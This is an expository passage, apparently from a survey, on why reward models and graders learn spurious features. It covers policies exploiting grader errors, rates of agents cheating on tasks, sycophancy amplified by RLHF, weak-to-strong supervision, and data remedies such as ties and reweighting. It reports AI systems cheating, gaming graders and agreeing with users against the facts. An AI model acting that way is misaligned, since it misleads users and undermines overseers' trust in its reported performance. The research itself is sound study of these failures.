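The kinds of mistakes the grader made help explain why size mattered so little. In the 7B runs, it gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or discussed a related topic. Writing such answers takes no special skill, and policies of all three sizes could do it from the start. In this respect, they were much more like Gao and colleagues' policies than Beigi and colleagues' models, which had to work out how the tests could fail.

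Replacing the grader had a much larger effect than changing the policy's size. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the strong judges on 83% of medical criteria, while a better one, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92%. With the better grader, the 7B policy's exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't rise during training. Across medical and science questions, the weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the better one. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train the larger policies against the better grader, so their results don't show whether a 32B policy would eventually find more of that grader's errors.

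A better grader couldn't correct flaws in the criteria. The strong judges preferred the 7B policy trained with the better grader to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained policy's answers were 2.8 times as long, and they were more complete but less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should contain, and very little to errors or padding it should avoid. The policy could therefore get a higher reward by adding material, much as it could under a reward model that favors length.

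### Comparing released models

Current commercial models differ widely in how often they cheat, but tests of them can't isolate the effect of size. In December 2026, the AI safety testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks when run as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and says the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

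This ranking doesn't show that larger models cheat less. The companies don't publish the models' sizes, and the models also differ in the tasks they trained on, the quality of their graders and how much effort their developers put into discouraging cheating. Even the two Google models belong to different generations. The scenarios measure what a model does after all of this training, whereas the experiments above gave policies of different sizes the same reward.

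The UK's AI Security Institute found smaller differences in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 475 runs for each. Sampling error is about 1.5 points on each figure, so these results show no clear trend across successive OpenAI models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute as attributing much of the variation to training methods, including alignment training, and not to capability alone. CyberScoop adds that the problem could get worse even if the rates stay constant, because more capable models may cheat more effectively.

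## Learning from supervisors who are wrong in a consistent way

A larger model can learn the intended feature from exceptions to a spurious rule only if the labels on those exceptions are right. When the people or models supplying the labels make mistakes, what the larger model learns depends a lot on whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

Suppose careless annotators and biased annotators both choose the better response in 70% of pairs. The careless ones make mistakes at random, so they are right 70% of the time on every kind of pair. The biased ones are wrong whenever the worse response agrees with the user, which happens in 30% of pairs, and right otherwise. A reward model that learns what the careless annotators usually choose will rank every kind of pair correctly. One that learns the biased annotators' choices perfectly will rank 70% of pairs correctly, and more of their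 labels will only bring it closer to 70%.

Random errors still shrink the differences between scores, and a model needs more data to average them out. But Aouad and colleagues reversed a third of their labels at random without losing the basic relationship between data and gold reward. A consistent error is more like length or formatting, because it is a pattern that a model can detect and use.

### What raters reward when the user is mistaken

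Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user against the facts, is the best-studied consistent error in human feedback. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from those features. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

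Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs, and also if it was truthful. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though its rank depended on the analysis. No feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A feature that raised it from 50% to 56% would have a log-odds weight of 0.24, somewhat less than the 0.32 for length.

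That average covers many conversations in which the user isn't mistaken about anything. For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. They compared corrections with deliberately persuasive sycophantic replies, each selected by a reward model from 4,096 attempts. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

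Human raters had the same weakness. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without internet access, and they chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no personal stake in them. Their errors were mostly on claims they couldn't check, where correct labels would matter most for training a reward model.

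The reward model could also distinguish truthful replies from sycophantic ones better than its ordinary scores suggest. When the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, the same model selected fewer sycophantic replies. Part of the problem was therefore reliance rather than detection, in the terms used for length. With or without the request, the model fell well short of an ideal scorer that always prefers the truth. When selecting from 4,096 replies to the hardest misconceptions, the model without the request chose a sycophantic one about 75% of the time. The ideal scorer did so about 25% of the time, presumably because it had no truthful reply to choose in those cases.

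Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Using it to select the best of up to 32 responses made an assistant less likely to change its answers to suit the user or to repeat the user's mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more favorable feedback on work that users said they liked. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been its only source.

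### When optimization makes a policy more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition that helps explain such mixed results. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the responses that the starting policy might write into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Because the ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight λ favors each response by a factor of exp(r / λ), where r is its reward, sycophancy on that prompt rises exactly when

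E[exp(r / λ) | agrees] > E[exp(r / λ) | corrects],

where E is an average over the starting policy's responses. In words, agreeing responses must be overrepresented among those with the highest rewards. When optimization is weak, meaning that λ is large, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards:

E[r | agrees] > E[r | corrects].

The two conditions can give opposite results. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0.5, while 99% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the other, unusually persuasive 1% have a reward of 5. The average reward for agreeing responses is 0.05, so weak optimization makes the policy less sycophantic. At λ = 1, the exponential averages are 2.47 for agreeing and 1.65 for correcting, so the policy becomes more sycophantic. A developer who tested only a lightly optimized policy would see an improvement and might not expect the reversal.

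The change also contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the starting policy's probability of endorsing the belief. A policy that almost never endorses it therefore has little sycophancy to amplify. This should keep the change small for a larger policy on questions it reliably answers correctly, whatever the user thinks.

The difference in average reward comes from the annotators. Let P be the probability that they prefer a particular agreeing response to a particular correction. Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic

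B = E[log(P / (1 − P))],

averaged over pairs with one response of each kind. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators' choices accurately, agreeing responses get a higher average reward exactly when B is positive.

B depends on both how often and how strongly annotators prefer one response. Suppose they choose a flattering reply over nine mediocre corrections 60% of the time, but over an excellent tenth correction only 1% of the time. They choose the flattering reply 54% of the time overall, but B is −0.09, so corrections have the higher average reward. A few very good corrections in the preference data can therefore outweigh many weak preferences for agreement.

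The theorem is directly relevant to size because it concerns a reward model with unlimited data and capacity. Such a model still rewards agreement, because it reproduces the annotators' preferences perfectly. Shapira and colleagues also give a version for imperfect models. If the true and predicted probabilities all lie between 10% and 90%, and the model's predictions are off by ε on average, the reward difference is at least B − ε / 0.09. With an average error of 5 percentage points, the model is certain to favor agreement only if B exceeds 0.56, which corresponds to a 64% preference for agreeing responses. With an error of 1 point, a 53% preference is enough. As a reward model becomes more accurate, it is therefore guaranteed to inherit even weak annotator biases that a less accurate model might miss.

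This is consistent with the audit by Fein and colleagues, in which the larger reward model was less sycophantic. Greater size can correct a model's errors about which answer is right, but it can't correct for a preference that the annotators really have.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made a policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The researchers instructed a model to agree or to correct, so these responses may differ from what a policy would write unprompted. But the match between prediction and outcome is good evidence for the mechanism, because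 they measured the reward difference on responses from a model other than the policy.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is λ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two exponential averages. In the example above, it is log(2.47 / 1.65), or about 0.41 points. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors. The researchers did not test this exact penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

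They also suggest that raters may favor agreement because they share the user's misconception. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. This conjecture can't be the whole explanation, because the crowd-workers in the misconception test judged other people's prompts.

### Does sycophancy grow with the size of the policy?

Early results suggested that sycophancy tends to rise with model size. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, among others, for this finding. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), the 2022 study found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. When the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's pretrained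 models in 2023, they showed little or no sycophancy. The more recent SYCON Bench, which puts 17 models under pressure over several turns of conversation, suggests that sycophancy falls with size. Yao and colleagues report that larger models and reasoning models resisted better in its tests, while alignment tuning made models give in more.

Yao and colleagues think that part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. Whether a suggestion changes an answer depends on how far it moves the model and on how firmly the model held the answer before. They measure firmness by the lead,

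lead = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer),

and define the push as the amount by which the suggestion reduces the lead. If a suggestion has a push of 2, it will change an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 3. A model can therefore change its answers less often without giving the user's opinion any less weight.

They measured both quantities in 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of training. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model already moved toward the named option, and a professor's claim moved it more than a claim from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so some of the push isn't deference. Post-training made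 the leads two to twenty times as large, which reduced the number of changed answers but didn't generally reduce the push.

The result was different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained version abandoned them more often. Even among the fifth of answers that the released models held most firmly, they gave up between 6% and 52%. In the Tülu 3 series, models gave in most often after learning to imitate example answers, and preference training reduced this. In OLMo 2, they gave in more often after each stage. Preference data is therefore not the only cause.

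Size mattered less than the stage of training. A plain suggestion from the user had a push of 2 to 4 on both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and of 1.4 to 2.8 on pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Models of different sizes did differ in whose claims influenced them most. The user's opinion had a push 0.5 greater than the professor's in the smallest pretrained Qwen model and 0.5 smaller in the largest, and this change with size was greater after post-training. When a source was described as usually wrong, post-trained Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters also discounted it much more than the 7-billion model did.

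In these size comparisons, the claims came before the question, so the results don't contradict SYCON Bench, where larger models resisted better in conversation. The comparisons also relied on the first letter of a multiple-choice answer, so they don't cover models that reason before answering.

### Weaker models as supervisors

It is hard to know what a model would have learned from better human raters, because nobody has their labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, avoided this difficulty by using a small model in place of the human. They trained it on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger student model on those labels, flaws included. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student outperforms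 its supervisor, and the researchers measure it as

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the performance of the copy trained on correct labels. A student that only matches its supervisor recovers 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling recovers 100%.

One of their smaller experiments shows how the measure works. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image network that classified 56.6% of test photographs correctly. The students were simple classifiers that used features from stronger pretrained networks. With features from a ResNet-50, a student reached 63.7% when trained on correct labels and 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's. The student trained on AlexNet's labels therefore beat AlexNet by 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, or 58% of the gap. With features from a stronger network, a student reached 74.9% on correct labels and 64.2% on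 AlexNet's. It was more accurate than the first student but recovered a smaller share of the gap, 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 42%.

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks, with the largest often recovering over 50%, but they recovered less on chess. Results were worst on reward modelling, where students recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when they were fairly close in size to their supervisors. For example, if a supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 75%, a student that recovers 10% of the gap is 61.5% accurate.

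The low figure may partly reflect the scoring, which counted a reward model's judgment as correct when it agreed with human preference labels. To recover the whole gap, a student would have had to learn any preference the raters had for long or agreeable answers. A student that judged quality better than the raters did could score lower as a result. This probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall, though, because the students improved so little on much less capable supervisors.

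Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them and training rewarded copying. But when the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. These findings are compatible because a strong student starts by applying what it learned in earlier training, which makes it much more accurate than its supervisor, and then gradually loses some of that advantage as it fits the supervisor's labels.

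Memorizing individual examples can't cause a decline within a single pass, so the student must be learning rules that predict when the supervisor will be wrong. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained to match the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Stopping training at the best point would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels.

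Results improved with a training loss that also rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradict the supervisor. On the language tasks, it raised the recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student. In reward modelling, the best method was additional training without labels, but the students remained far below the ceiling. Rewarding confidence is also risky when the student has a spurious preference of its own, because it would strengthen that preference too.

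### Errors that are easy to imitate

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues reproduced the contrast between careless and biased annotators by testing whether the kind of error matters when the error rate stays the same. They built simple classifiers for science questions from the internal features of a language model. The supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its predictions exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the labels contained both kinds of error, the student removed most of the random errors but ended up about as accurate as the original supervisor.

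They also constructed false labels on several language tasks. In one version, the labels were wrong for the longest inputs, and students learned this error much faster than the more complicated mistakes of a real weak model. When the errors were random, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Length is again the easy feature to learn, but here it predicts the supervisor's mistakes rather than its preferences.

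The most extreme test resembled sycophancy. The researchers ended every prompt with the supervisor's opinion, "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", and asked what the student thought. The labels always matched the stated opinion, so a student could fit them all by agreeing. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. Strong students evidently did well only when the supervisor was hard to imitate.

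*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) finds a related distinction in linear regression with a ridge penalty. A supervisor with too small a penalty fits noise in its training labels, and a student with its own penalty can remove some of that noise and outperform the supervisor. A supervisor with too large a penalty consistently underestimates every effect, and its student can never outperform it. The requirements are stricter for overparameterized students, which need a penalty above a certain minimum, and in some cases no penalty is enough.

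In that setting, the student has no better features than its supervisor. The same paper analyzes a neural network student that learned a difficult, general feature in pretraining. This student can learn an easy, task-specific feature from the supervisor's labels without losing the difficult one. That is closer to what people hope for from a strong language model.

### When the supervisor learned from unbalanced data

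*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers a supervisor that learned a spurious correlation from its training data. The share of minority examples, those that break the correlation, can differ between the supervisor's training data (share s), the data it labels for the student (share u) and the test data (share t).

Their theory concerns regression, and it assumes that the stronger model represents the difference between the groups more simply. In the easiest case, where supervisor and student represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data, their errors are proportional to

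- supervisor: p + D(t − s)²
- student: 1 + D(u − s)²

Here D measures how far apart the groups are, and p, which is at least 2, rises with the complexity of the supervisor's representation. The next table uses invented values, p = 2 and D = 20, and a test in which both groups are equally common.

| Minority share in supervisor's data | Minority share in student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
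|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |

The student does best when its data has the same mix of groups as its supervisor's. With a different mix, it can do worse than the supervisor, however many labels it gets. In the last two rows, balancing the student's data makes its error five times as large. This happens because the supervisor's labels are most accurate, on average, for the mix of groups it trained on, and balanced data gives the student many more examples of the kind that the supervisor labels poorly.

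Liu and colleagues saw this pattern on four image datasets, including Waterbirds, with students and supervisors built on five pretrained networks. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, adding minority examples to the student's data helped. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, students outperformed it if their own data was equally unbalanced, but by less as their data became more balanced. This was true for average accuracy and, in datasets with a clear worst group, for accuracy on that group.

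As a remedy, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with the supervisor less severely. The loss is (1 − p^q) / q, where p is now the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label and q is between 0 and 1. When p is 1%, the ordinary loss of −log p is 4.6, while this loss is 1.8 for q = 0.5. Labels to which the student gives a very low probability therefore have less influence. The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons across the four datasets. Accuracy on the worst group rose by a relative 21% on Waterbirds, and by 4% and 8% on two other datasets.

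When the supervisor is biased, the remedy works partly by discarding minority examples, which the student tends to be less confident about. Such examples helped larger models on HANS because people had labeled them correctly. If a biased supervisor labels them, the student can learn the supervisor's bias from them instead.

The theory also assumes an easier case than learning from human raters. In the theory, the true labels depend only on the intended feature plus random noise, so the supervisor's error comes from having too little data and would disappear with enough. Raters who prefer agreement would still prefer it however many examples they saw. The experiments are limited too, because the researchers trained only the final layer of image classifiers and no reward models.

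### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

A student can correct its supervisor only on examples where the two would make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

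where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full version also uses the models' probabilities and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

The researchers trained student models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, using 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, since it fell to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between student and supervisor. The remaining association is moderate and doesn't prove that making the models less similar would help.

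Students also learned things from their supervisors that they wouldn't have learned from correct labels alone. When the supervisor was wrong and a student trained on correct labels was right, the supervisor's own students were right 71.9% of the time. When the supervisor was right and the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the supervisor's students were right 42.2% of the time. Burns and colleagues use the performance of a student trained on correct labels as the ceiling. This may be too low, since a student could in principle combine its own knowledge with its supervisor's.

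Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is compatible with the finding that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, because Burns and colleagues paired strong students with much weaker supervisors, while Goel and colleagues compared models of about the same ability. Together, the results suggest that a supervisor nearly as strong as its student gives more accurate labels than a weak one, but shares more of the student's mistakes and leaves the student less room to correct them.

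Judges have the same problem. Goel and colleagues found that each of nine judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, after accounting for accuracy. Using a judge from a different company than the policy would remove the judge's direct favoritism toward its own text, but wouldn't guarantee that the two make independent errors. All of these measurements come from questions with fixed answers, so the overlap in judgements of style or helpfulness could be larger or smaller.

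### People supervising stronger systems

A reward model trained on human labels can learn to judge quality or to predict what raters will say. Suppose raters label 10,000 comparisons and are consistently wrong about 1,500. A model that judges quality perfectly will contradict 1,500 labels, while one that predicts the raters perfectly will contradict none. Training favors the second, and held-out labels from the same raters won't reveal the problem. A large model that has to fit every label would also have fewer exceptions to memorize if it learned to predict the raters, by the same count used for image classifiers.

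Whether a model learns its raters' errors depends partly on how easy the raters are to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may be too encouraging. Their student models seemed to have difficulty reproducing a small model's errors, but a future model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may predict human errors very well. The students' pretraining text also showed people doing many of these tasks, so the relevant knowledge was probably easy to elicit. Knowledge that no one has written down could be harder to elicit.

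More labels of the same kind won't solve this, since they make a consistent error easier to learn. Better-informed raters could help. The crowd-workers in the misconception test couldn't look anything up, and they would probably have made fewer errors if they could. Even a few independently checked answers help a developer notice when a reward model's true accuracy starts to fall while its agreement with the raters is still rising.

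Another option is to train only on cases that people can judge reliably and hope that the model extends what it learns to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with correct labels and got mixed results. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often performed well, though adding harder examples generally improved accuracy. In chess, they trained models on puzzles that are easy for people and tested them on puzzles of all difficulties. The models improved on average, including on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training and sometimes slightly worse.

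## Whether changing the data works better than changing the size

Suppose someone trains a robot arm to pick up the larger of two boxes, and in every comparison the larger box is red and the smaller one is blue. A reward model that scores redness fits these labels as well as one that scores box size. A larger reward model might still score box size because of what it learned in pretraining, but the labels would not favor size over redness.

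Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem with cubes in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. They trained one reward model on a picking task and a placing task together. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, and the test swapped the colors. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the right movement in the test.

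| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, picking | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Standard training, placing | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Training with reasons, picking | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Training with reasons, placing | 74.7% | 84.7% | 94.0% | 92.0% |

Hwang and colleagues call the gains from adding data in standard training marginal, because the new comparisons have the same confound as the old ones. That slightly understates the gains, since ten times the data raised accuracy by 12 points on picking and 10 on placing. But 200 comparisons with reasons worked about as well as 2,000 without them.

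The reason was a short sentence, "the cube is larger", which a fixed language model turned into a direction in the space where the reward model represents movements. Training then split each score into a part along that direction and a remainder. It used the first part to predict the label and penalized any difference in the remainder. The method still helped when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. However, all the reasons were synthetic and correct, and people often explain their choices incompletely. The researchers didn't vary model size.

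Adding different tasks also helped. When the reward model used camera images and was trained only on picking, it scored 16.7% with the colors swapped, so it was mostly relying on color. Adding a second task in which the larger cube was blue made no difference. With four tasks, two of them with a larger blue cube, accuracy on picking rose to 53.3%.

### How few biased pairs it takes

A very small amount of data can also create a bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with about 72,000 preference pairs and removed every pair that contained bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had bold text or a list and the other was the same text without that formatting. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs that differed only in format, so an unbiased model should choose the formatted version about half the time.

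| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest amount tested was only about 500 pairs. But the deletions had left the model no other evidence about bold text or lists, and none of the 500 or so pairs contradicted the rule. Policies trained with DPO on labels from the biased reward models used the formats more, although the starting model already used them often.

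Zhang and colleagues used only one model size, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Larger pretrained models learned more from the 727 exceptions in MultiNLI, which suggests that a larger reward model might need even fewer biased examples to acquire a bias and might also need fewer counterexamples to lose one.

Deleting the pairs that contain a format does not reliably stop a model from relying on it. Deletion discards a lot of useful data, and it removes the pairs in which the format was misleading along with those in which it was helpful. The slight preference for bold text that remained in the first row could come from pretraining, or it could be noise, since it is only about two standard errors above 50%.

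### How counterexamples and ties work

The one-feature reward model from earlier shows how different additions to the data change the weight on length. Its only input is which response is longer. If longer responses win a share p of pairs, training gives length a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the data starts with 100,000 pairs, and we add counterexamples, in which the shorter response wins, or ties, in which the responses are equally good but differ in length and the winner is chosen at random.

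| Pairs added | Longer response wins | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 0.32 |
| 100,000 from the same source | 58.0% | 0.32 |
| 8,000 counterexamples | 53.7% | 0.15 |
| 16,000 counterexamples | 50.0% | 0 |
| 32,000 counterexamples | 43.9% | −0.24 |
| 100,000 ties | 54.0% | 0.16 |
| 300,000 ties | 52.0% | 0.08 |

Counterexamples work quickly but can overshoot, leaving a model that penalizes length. Discarding 16,000 of the pairs that longer responses won would also bring the weight on length to zero, much as subsampling did for the image classifiers. This example would need far more ties, but they can't push the weight below zero.

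To see why, let m be the difference between a model's scores for the two responses in a tie. Each response is equally likely to be the labeled winner, so the average loss is

−½ [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)].

The loss on a tie is 0.69 when m is zero and 1.13 when m is 2 or −2, so any difference in score raises the loss. Because the responses are equally good, the difference can only come from the spurious feature, and training therefore reduces the weight on that feature. The weight on quality has no direct effect on a tie because it multiplies a quality difference of zero.

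Balancing real data on one feature doesn't always stop a reward model from relying on it. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets by length in 2023, the correlation between length and reward fell on the technical answers but stayed strong on the automatically labeled conversations. This fits the theory of Moya and colleagues, in which a model can also put weight on length because length correlates with quality.

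In the same theory, a model's loss in use has two parts. The estimation error disappears as data grows, but the error caused by the change in how spurious features relate to quality remains. In an experiment with a small neural network, when the researchers reversed the spurious correlation, accuracy stayed near 25% however much ordinary data they added. With ties, it reached about 70%.

How much ties help depends on how many there are and how strongly they differ. If ordinary pairs make up a share α of the training data, and the spurious features vary equally in every direction, the weight on them falls to at most

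αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

of its former size, where λ and σ² measure how much those features vary in ordinary pairs and in ties. With α = 0.3 and equal variation, that is 30%. If the ties vary five times as much, it is 8%. A pair with one very long and one very short response is therefore a more useful tie than a pair that differs by ten words.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and building age were only correlated with quality. With ordinary DPO, the model was 92% accurate on familiar data and 64% accurate when the misleading correlations were reversed. Training with ties raised the second figure to 87% and didn't change the first. The main results don't compare model sizes.

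### Choosing the ties

A model learns nothing from a tie if it already gives both responses the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this to get more out of a small number of ties. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs. They make candidate ties by changing only the spurious features of preferred responses. They aim to choose the k ties that most reduce the average squared contribution of spurious features to the model's score differences.

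An exact ranking requires an estimate of how the whole model would respond to each tie. The cheaper method simply picks the ties with the largest score difference in either direction. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

m × tanh(m / 2),

so a tie with a difference of 2 is worth about 12 times as much as one with a difference of 0.5. The hyperbolic tangent measures how hard the tie pushes on the weights. The other factor of m appears because a large difference also suggests that the push is in a useful direction.

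The researchers tested this on the hotel task and on a second task in which the safer of two responses usually had more emojis. The table shows accuracy with the correlations reversed, using 500 ties.

| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel data, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. The language model had only 1 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test another size. Which ties work best probably depends on the model. If a larger reward model already gives length little weight, ties that differ in length will have little to correct, and ties that differ in tone might help more.

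In both tie papers, the researchers created the spurious features, so they knew how to change them without affecting quality. Developers of ordinary reward models lack this advantage and need someone to judge that two responses are equally good. As discussed under the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, ties can't improve a model beyond the best available judgement of quality. They can only make it rely less on what looks good at a glance and more on what looks good after careful checking. A false tie could do harm. If raters see no difference between a true answer and a persuasive false one, labeling the pair at random teaches the model to ignore whatever separates them, including whether an answer is true.

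Ordinary preference data may already contain many ties. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) trained models to answer questions about documents, with a reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In about two thirds of the pairs, the rejected answer was also factually right and differed only in style. The method reverses the labels on those pairs and weights them so that their style effect cancels the style effect of the remaining pairs. For example, if two pairs have a factual difference and three differ only in style, each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3, and 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. This version improved accuracy, while ordinary DPO on the same answers didn't. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and it assumes that style differs in the same way in every pair, which is much less likely when the responses come from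 many writers.

### Giving misleading pairs less weight

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original labels but gives less weight to pairs that a reward model seems to be fitting through style. It uses simple rules to rewrite the preferred response with less formatting, padding or stock phrasing. Unlike counterfactual augmentation, it uses the rewritten responses only to test the model, not to train it. If the preferred response leads by 1.5 points before rewriting and by 0.9 afterwards, the pair's sensitivity is the difference, 0.6, and its weight falls from 1 to 0.4. The weight falls further if the rewritten response loses the comparison, but never below 0.1.

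This is one of the few remedies researchers have tested at two model sizes with the same preference data. The table shows accuracy on the hard and easy parts of RM-Bench. In the easy part, the right answer has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 91.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reweighted | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 90.3% | 49.8% |
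| Qwen3-8B, reweighted | 90.4% | 54.4% |

On the hard part, reweighting the data helped the 4B model about as much as doubling its size. The 8B model gained about half as much from reweighting, perhaps because it relied less on style to begin with. The standard 8B model still beat the reweighted 4B model on two broader benchmarks. However, the 8B model also trained on longer texts, so size isn't the only difference between them.

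The weights have to be updated as the model trains. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, lower than with standard training. A model that hasn't yet learned to use style can't be used to identify which pairs will encourage it to do so.

Even with reweighting, both models were close to chance on the hard part. One reason to expect this, from Yamamoto and Kawahara, is that reducing the weight of style-only pairs leaves the style signal in all the others. In their five-pair example, dropping the three style-only pairs would still leave two that reward the same style. Removing that signal requires pairs that reward the opposite style.

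### When removing one bias strengthens another

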